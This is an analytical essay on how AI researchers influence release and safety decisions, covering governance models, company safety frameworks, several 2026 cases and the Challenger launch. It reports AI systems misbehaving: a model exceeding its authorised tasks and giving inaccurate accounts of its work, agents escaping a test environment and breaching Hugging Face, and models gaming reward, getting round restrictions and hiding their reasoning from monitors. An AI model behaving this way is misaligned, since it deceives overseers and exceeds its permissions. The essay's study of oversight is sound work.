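# Researchers' influence over release and safety decisions in AI companies and state projects

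## What researchers can influence, and how influence is recognised

Frontier models are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build most of them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Governments can also run their own projects. The scientists and engineers who train and test these models usually know more than anyone else about what the models can do and how they fail. But executives, boards, ministers or military commanders usually make the final decisions, so researchers who want a different outcome have to persuade them, bargain with them or appeal to someone with more authority.

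Researchers have tried to influence release and safety decisions through review procedures, board seats, the scarcity of their skills, petitions, agreements with colleagues at rival organisations, and warnings to outsiders. Scientists in aerospace, biology and nuclear weapons faced the same problem long before AI companies existed. Comparing these attempts requires establishing which decision was open, how strong a position the researchers held, and whether they changed the outcome.

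### The decisions at stake

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, which commits money and computing power for months. Leaders can revisit it by pausing the run, changing its conditions or calling off its next stage. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios report, described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic debating whether to stop training more advanced models or to keep future ones inside the laboratories. Anthropic told Axios that, to strengthen safety, it had postponed a stage of pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data.

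Researchers can next influence a model's design, including the data, the rewards used in training, and whether the model writes out its reasoning in a form that people can read. These choices affect monitorability, meaning how reliably overseers can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the company's flagship model in September, has a chapter of more than 25 pages on monitorability. By the time a pre-release review detects a fall in monitorability, most of the training is over, so researchers who care about it need a say in the design much earlier.

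Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff, is a separate decision from release. Before OpenAI widened internal use of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its programming tool Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The company had reason to be careful because Astra was the first model it released to the public that met its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. Limiting a model to internal use does not remove the risk, as Anthropic also told Axios.

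The next decision is release, which is seldom a simple yes or no. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter default limits on help with cybersecurity, and according to Infobae, the company has admitted that these limits obstruct some legitimate research on software flaws. The last decision is whether to accept a particular customer or use, including a military one. A company may face this decision years after release, about a model its researchers built for other purposes.

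Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Charters and laws differ, but it normally lies with these people:

| Decision | In a company | In a state project |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Chief executive and heads of research; the board for the largest spending | The ministry or agency that pays for the programme |
| Choose the design | Research leads | The project's technical director |
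| Use the model internally | Senior technical and security executives | The laboratory's director, under government security rules |
| Release the model | Chief executive, under the board's oversight | The minister or head of agency, who may hand it only to other agencies |
| Accept a customer or military use | Chief executive and heads of sales or policy | Military command and the head of government |

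Researchers hold formal authority mainly in the second row. Elsewhere they depend on whatever position the organisation gives them, or on pressure.

### Grades of authority

A researcher's position in any of these decisions can be anything from very weak to very strong:

1. Managers inform her of the decision, before or after they take it.
2. They consult her beforehand, and may ignore what she tells them.
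3. They owe her a written answer, so that overruling her leaves a record with reasons.
4. She can delay the decision, for instance until a test is complete.
5. She can veto it.
6. She can appoint or remove the person who decides.

The step from the third grade to the fourth is larger than it looks, because giving information and explanations takes a decision-maker little effort, while a delay costs money when a rival is about to release. The top grade ranks above the veto because an executive who can dismiss the veto holder can usually get around the veto.

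Researchers can have extensive access and still have a low grade of influence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators may see intermediate versions of models, source code and training data, and may talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The arrangements ITPro describes cover access, analysis and public reporting, but not the power to stop a training run.

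Rules can also give researchers influence without naming them. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy, meaning that with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That classification required stronger safeguards. When a policy ties a consequence to a measurement, the people who do the measuring gain some control over the outcome, provided that executives accept the measurement and don't change the policy.

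### Exit and voice

A low-ranking researcher can still object or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their standard names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice is staying and speaking up to try to improve a firm, organisation or country that has become unsatisfactory, and exit is leaving it. Loyalty affects the choice, since a person attached to an organisation will put up with more before leaving and will fight harder to change it.

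Leaving (exit) and objecting (voice) can work against each other. Hirschman's examples include the Nigerian railways and public schools, which didn't improve when dissatisfied customers left and lost the people most likely to complain effectively. He wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members left. If the researchers who worry most about safety resign from an AI company, a smaller and less expert group is left to raise the next objection. But a credible threat to leave can strengthen voice by making managers listen.

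Hirschman also distinguished "immigrants", who leave and stop caring, from "émigrés", who leave and keep fighting from outside. A researcher who resigns over the dangers of a model is likely to be an émigré, because she lives with the consequences of its release wherever she works. Such resignations are rare in government, and the same chapter of Hirschman's book discusses how extremely reluctant American officials are to resign in protest against policies they oppose.

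Hirschman's original comparison favoured exit because leaving was generally easy unless loyalty held a person back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He later judged this too simple, after the wave of protest that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970. The difficulty of using voice varies with circumstances, and an employer can increase it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the bodies they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety at the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI defended the dismissals and alleged a breach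 of trust. Whichever account is right, the letter is a clear case of voice that bypassed the executives, used by researchers who could no longer speak from inside the company.

### Formal and real authority

Hirschman's categories describe what a dissatisfied researcher can do, but they do not explain why an executive with the right to decide so often approves what her staff propose. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this mathematically. They call effective control of a decision *real authority* and attribute it to information. Shareholders have limited control over directors, and top executives, who may dominate them, often approve whatever their own divisions propose.

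In the model a superior has the formal right to choose among several projects, and an expert works under her. The projects look alike until someone investigates. At least one is bad enough that nobody would pick blindly, and choosing no project yields zero. Investigating takes effort that each would rather avoid. The superior's effort gives her a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the expert's gives him a probability e. If the superior learns, she picks the project she likes best. If only the expert learns, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because she has no better information. If neither learns, she picks none.

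The expert therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If a well-informed expert has e = 0.8 and his superior has little time to study the question, so that E = 0.3, he effectively decides with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If she studies it closely and E = 0.8, the probability drops to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, even though his knowledge and her formal rights are unchanged.

The fall is even larger than this, because an expert who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate and so puts in less effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he chooses his effort e so that (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is his benefit from getting his favourite project and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. Suppose the cost grows with the square of e and the expert chooses e = 0.8 when E = 0.3. When E rises to 0.8, he cuts e to about 0.23, and his real authority falls to about 0.05.

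The superior also puts more effort into investigating when the decision matters more to her, when the expert is less likely to have an answer, and when she trusts his preferences less. This implies that researchers in AI companies should have the most real authority over technical design, where executives have little reason to master the details, and the least over the release of a flagship product, which executives will study for themselves. But a superior checks less and approves more when she has too many subordinates or when the decision is urgent because the product will soon be obsolete. This benefits whoever made the proposal, which under commercial pressure may well be the product team rather than the safety researchers.

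### Why superiors follow advice, and when they stop

Ignorance alone does not make a superior defer. She also has to expect some gain from what the expert wants. Aghion and Tirole represent this with two congruence parameters, α and β. If B is the superior's profit from her own favourite project, the expert's favourite gives her αB on average. If b is the expert's benefit from his favourite, hers gives him βb. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that the two people prefer the same one. The superior's expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is then

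EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The basic model keeps α above zero, so an uninformed superior always gains by accepting the expert's proposal. Without that assumption, she may do better to refuse. Suppose a proposal would earn the company 10 with probability 0.7 and lose it 30 with probability 0.3. The average is 7 − 9 = −2, so a superior who knows only these odds should refuse. If the probability of the good result is 0.8, the average is +2 and she should accept. The break-even probability is 0.75. An executive who thinks her safety staff would hold back almost any model therefore has a reason to discount their advice, however much they know.

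Evidence can fix this. Aghion and Tirole point out that when some projects would lose the superior money, she can withhold approval until the expert shows her that his is not one of them. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can check for herself. An evaluation that an executive's own staff can rerun is close to hard information, but a researcher's sense that a model is behaving oddly is soft, and how much it counts depends on how far the executive trusts the researcher.

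Sharing evidence weakens the expert's position, though, because a better informed superior needs him less. In the model, he gains by helping her learn only if β is greater than e. An expert with e = 0.8 would stay quiet unless her favourite project gave him, on average, more than 80 per cent of the benefit he would get from his own. The model fits a division manager guarding a budget better than a researcher who wants the company to avoid a disaster and does not mind who gets the credit. But it does suggest why staff who distrust their leaders may tell them less.

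The model overstates an objector's influence in one respect. Its default is that no project goes ahead, so an expert can stop one by withholding a proposal. In a company with a launch date, the launch often goes ahead unless someone stops it. A researcher who objects is then asking the executive to give up money she expects to earn, and needs stronger evidence than someone proposing a new product.

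### The test of influence

Researchers influence a decision if the decider would have chosen differently without them. They may change the date, conditions or scope of a release, or prevent it. Consultation that leaves a plan unchanged is not influence, and neither is a veto that nobody had reason to use. Even researchers with real authority may not influence a decision, because an executive may approve a recommendation that matches what she had already planned.

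Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so the test requires ruling out other explanations. An incident may have forced the change, regulators or politicians may have demanded it, it may have benefited the company commercially, or executives may already have held the same view. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The company said it held the model back because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Findings of that kind come from people who test models, which is some evidence that researchers influenced the decision.

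The rival explanations are also strong. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which test versions of their models gained access to outside platforms. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for the business customers over whom the two companies compete. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Political pressure is easier to document for the agreements with outside evaluators, which OpenAI linked to its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro. Executives' own views are another possible explanation. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on 22 November for a limit on the advance of the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Pachocki is both a researcher and a senior leader, and if someone in his position makes a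 decision because of his own concerns, it does not show that the staff below him had influence.

The best evidence of researchers' influence is a record of what executives intended before the researchers spoke. Timing also helps, as does comparison with a similar decision on which researchers kept silent. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefited from past decisions, observing whose favour others in the organisation seek, and counting how often superiors overrule their staff. They warn that this count misleads where subordinates censor themselves, since someone who expects a refusal may never ask. Influence can also be hidden when executives drop a plan because they expect their researchers to resist it.

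One can apply the test to security at OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, relaying Reuters, reported that staff had warned for years about overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools, and that the warnings had reached the executives and the board. OpenAI answered that separate systems with restricted access protect its most sensitive projects. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, according to one of the sources, the company moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to work on security. The timing suggests that the break-in, rather than the warnings, prompted the move. The warnings may still have shaped what the engineers were told to fix. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed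 had also worked on the investigation of the break-in, so the executives probably learned some of the lessons of the incident from their own staff.

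## How a release decision passes through an AI company

Staff warnings may reach executives by chance or through a company procedure for collecting them. The main AI companies have put such procedures into safety frameworks, which are public documents that list dangerous capabilities, describe tests for them and specify the safeguards that the results require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. The frameworks create release gates, points at which a model must pass a review before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it.

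### From test results to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps of a release decision. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each capability has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development.

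Staff start with automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the strongest settings and tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. This is a tester's best opportunity to object. If she suspects that the model performed badly on purpose, or that the tests were too easy, she can say so in the report, which informs everyone later in the process.

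The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. It weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide the finding. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group then recommends launch, asks for more testing or proposes other conditions. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, which probably makes it more likely to recommend launch in doubtful cases.

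OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the company's Preparedness Framework. They appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles its internal disagreements. The group therefore has a right to advise, but it can delay a launch only for as long as leaders are willing to wait. Leaders don't have to respond to the group in writing, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

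A researcher outside the group has fewer ways to influence a release. She may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can limit what it shares when the information is very sensitive. This gives her some indirect influence, since an executive who overrules the group knows that colleagues can find out. She can also report a suspected breach of the framework, or a problem with how the company applies it, and OpenAI promises to investigate. But OpenAI does not have to delay the launch during the investigation. She also has little to report if she thinks the leadership followed every step and still made a reckless decision.

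### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final judgement with the chief executive on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the company could deploy it. Staff could also report breaches to the officer anonymously. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, took the post in October 2024 while also serving as chief science officer. A scientist therefore had formal authority over release, which is rare, but as a co-founder he also had the interests of an owner.

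Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, relies on Risk Reports. In these, the company describes its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause catastrophe and the measures against this, and argues whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have outsiders review them. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request such a review since April and approves the choice of reviewers, but neither power lets it stop a launch. The log also records that staff have been able to inquire informally about a possible breach since February. This smaller change may matter more to them, because a researcher who is unsure whether a colleague has broken a rule no longer has to begin with an accusation.

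Google DeepMind requires approval before it releases a model. When a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February of that year that general release would follow only if a "corporate governance body" reviewed and approved the safety case. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, with further reviews for products built on those models. The power to approve seems stronger than a right to advise, but whether it gives researchers any power depends on who sits in the forum and whose objection counts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a new section on governance, which the outside critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework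 v3.1* calls "thin". The critique adds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Who tests | Staff, with outside evaluators when OpenAI thinks it necessary | Staff; outsiders may review the resulting report | Staff, with outside parties where appropriate |
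| Main document | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Report | Safety case |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the risks | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board | Google's senior management |
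| What a dissenter can do | Ask for a summary of the recommendation; report a breach | Report a breach anonymously; inquire informally | Use the company's general reporting channels |
| Review before internal use | For some internal agents under version 2; at every stage since November 2026 | Yes, described in the August 2026 Risk Report | For some large-scale internal uses |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The Associated Press (2026) attributed the decision to security concerns "voiced by its researchers", which is among the most direct public statements of researchers' influence for any frontier model.

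*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes in more detail the two faults that OpenAI named. The model did not check with users before going beyond its authorised tasks, and it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, in some tests giving an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced the result and told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to the Associated Press, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in a model that works alone, so the unauthorised behaviour was closely tied to a selling point.

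Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Neither the Associated Press nor Rai names anyone, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that "we" hold back models when they need more time. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. Jain may have been that person, in which case the head of the safety staff had the power to stop a flagship release. Or the Safety Advisory Group may have advised against the launch, and Altman may have agreed. He may also have already wanted a delay, since he had joined other executives that month in calling for slower development. The people who ran the tests would have had far more influence in some of these cases than in others.

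It is also unclear what the bar was. The framework's thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, which don't include overstepping instructions or misreporting work. Such behaviour is relevant to the safeguards, because a company can't easily claim that its model reliably follows instructions when it doesn't. But the framework gives no failure rate that would rule out a launch, and the press accounts give none for GPT-6.1 Astra. The testers had considerable real authority if the bar was a number that staff had fixed beforehand, but if it was a judgement made after the results came in, the authority belonged to whoever made it.

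OpenAI was also in a good position to wait. It had started selling its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that same month, so a delay of one version hurt it much less than delaying a product it needed to answer a competitor would have.

### Deadlines set before testing

GPT-4o was a product of that kind. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The testers then had about a week to do their work. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that the testing met the company's obligations but that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that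 later analysis had put the model above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, one of the risks the company then tracked.

OpenAI had adopted a safety framework the year before, and cited it at the AI summit in Seoul eight days after the launch. The company therefore had a written process for release decisions, and rushed testing weakened that process without anyone having to skip it. Testers with a week can run their existing tests but have little time to follow up an odd result, and readers then take a report that lists no problems as a sign that the model is safe.

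The 2025 version deals with part of the problem by separating automated tests, which can keep up with frequent launches, from slower deep dives that check whether the automated tests can be trusted. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive before it makes a recommendation. But the framework sets no minimum time for testing, and the people who choose the launch date still make the final decision. OpenAI's conduct changed more than the framework did. Newspapers reported that it cut back testing to keep GPT-4o's launch date, but it dropped the October date for GPT-6.1 Astra because of the test results.

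Deadlines in a safety policy can also rush the testers. The first version of Anthropic's policy required new evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid hurried work. I am less suspicious of this change than of most cases in which a company loosens a rule it has just broken, because Anthropic used the three extra days to improve the tests.

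### Thresholds that leaders can rewrite

According to GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's policy promised that the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level before adequate protections were ready. A researcher who showed that a model had reached that level without those protections could therefore, in principle, trigger a pause.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic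 concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It has also promised to follow stricter rules when it is confident that its main competitors are doing the same.

The argument is serious, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep protects no one. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a gain in transparency and accountability, and the Risk Reports do give outsiders more to examine. Inside the company, though, the rewrite moved power away from the researchers who evaluate its models. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but that decision belongs to executives, and a researcher with the right evidence can no longer hold them to a duty to pause. Removing that duty also narrowed the reporting channel, because researchers can report only breaches of rules that exist.

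Measurement had also become harder. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research now required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Under the present definition, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. To apply this test, someone has to estimate the normal rate and decide how much of the increase to credit to AI. Two competent researchers could disagree by enough to change the answer, and the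 executive who chooses between their estimates would then decide whether the threshold has been reached.

Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect. Some of the changes were corrections that readers had asked for, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists revisions to the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A policy that changes this often is hard for researchers to use as a stable standard when they argue with their managers.

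OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, a risk for which GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded the limit, because OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments to the framework, but OpenAI's leadership decides on them, as it does on launches.

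The rule for Critical models appeared stricter. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began to rewrite the framework when Astra approached the cybersecurity threshold in August 2026, and introduced monitoring that added about 20 per cent to its computing needs. On 1 September it declared that Astra had met the threshold. Measuring Astra's capabilities changed what OpenAI did, but the company still decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue development.

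A simpler measure would leave less room for this. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed industry limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts the objections that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

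### Reorganised teams

A company can weaken a release gate without changing its framework by moving the people who supply the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, telling ETV Bharat that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

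Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, divided by subject, but disagree about whether the result is still a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin concludes that no single team now has a complete view.

This matters for influence because a separate team has a head who can object on its behalf and members who compare notes. An evaluator who works inside a product or research group may report to someone responsible for a launch. OpenAI's reply partly answers this concern, since the subject leaders all report to the head of safety, who can combine their findings. But this arrangement also leaves one person to speak for them, and if she and the executives settle a disagreement, nobody else need hear about it. Johannes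 Heidecke, a safety leader, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had both recently left the company, so fewer senior people remained who could take an objection to the top executives. The framework did not prevent the change, because it sets out the duties of the Safety Advisory Group but does not require a single team to do the testing.

Jain announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reported reorganisation. The change may have affected the testers in other ways, but it did not stop them from producing results that blocked a launch.

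### Gates placed only before public release

A review before launch can't prevent harm that has already happened, and an early trial may not count as a launch. In late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had mixed in results from an early version of the model before the board had reviewed it. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors, who were in charge of oversight, learned of the missed approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor.

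The rules are now broader. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, any large change in how it deploys an existing one, and some agents used only by its own staff. An early trial that OpenAI ran for ordinary users would fall under it. It is less clear what would happen if a partner ran the trial with its own copy of the model, since the framework binds only OpenAI and doesn't create a joint board. Microsoft published its own framework in 2025.

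Companies have also started reviewing models earlier, during development. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents escaped from a test environment and caused damage before any launch review could have applied. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities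 appear in AI models in ways that aviation or nuclear engineers seldom face.

By November OpenAI had a procedure that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research the company keeps models off the live internet, and it tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the isolation failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

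More decision points give researchers more chances to object, and early objections are easier to accept because nobody has yet promised the model to customers. But OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions made at each stage, which leaves unclear whether a worried researcher can insist on a review. The November post also does not specify who signs off when the group is not involved.

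### The debate over unreleased models

By late 2026, some staff doubted whether any review could make the newest models fit for release. For *AI employees sound alarm*, the Axios report behind Exame's account of the staff debate, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. All of them spoke anonymously, and "many" is imprecise, so the report shows that the view exists at both companies but not how common it is.

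Their argument rests on two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing by cheating, which can include getting round safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. If that is right, the evidence that every release gate depends on becomes less reliable as models improve, and a safety case that looks complete may still be wrong.

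The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve these problems with more time. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access only through narrower products, in areas such as mathematics or business software. A third group wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Keeping models internal would appeal to a company because it could still use its best model to do research and build products. The most powerful models would then never reach the public launch review, when outsiders learn most about them. Several employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, or that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

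OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, citing its postponement of pre-training as an example. Anthropic addressed the substance of the staff's argument, and its answer is evidence against the view that internal use is the safe compromise. Neither company, in its reply, offered employees a larger part in the decision.

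The delay lasted six weeks, and Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had made the decision independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom. That makes it a more promising case of researchers' influence than OpenAI's 11-day halt, which followed directly from a model's escape. It would be convincing if Anthropic's researchers had asked for the delay while its executives still planned to go ahead, but the published accounts do not identify who proposed it.

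## Dissent and stop-work rules in aerospace and nuclear safety

After fatal aerospace accidents, official inquiries have publicly questioned engineers and managers, which nobody has done with the people behind Anthropic's delay. The inquiries' records trace engineers' objections hour by hour. In response, agencies wrote rules meant to make such objections harder to ignore. Nuclear regulators wrote comparable rules for their own staff.

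### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. A pair of rubber O-rings was meant to seal each joint. Thiokol's engineers had advised against the launch the evening before. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, reconstructed that evening's argument from testimony.

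NASA certified each flight in four steps, from the contractors (Level IV) through project managers at its centres (Level III) and the shuttle programme manager (Level II) to an associate administrator in Washington (Level I). Since 1982, NASA had classed the booster joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after finding damage to a secondary O-ring, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights unless someone waived it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. Officials at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

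On 27 January forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol engineers met that afternoon, and in a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m. they said they thought the launch should be delayed. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, took this as a recommendation to delay and wanted to alert Level II. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers had only raised questions that needed study, and decided not to pass the matter up.

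The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that the O-rings had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. In tests, the secondary O-ring could stay in contact with the metal for roughly the first 170 milliseconds, but was less likely to seal after that. Cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the primary O-ring might seal too late for the secondary to take over. Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

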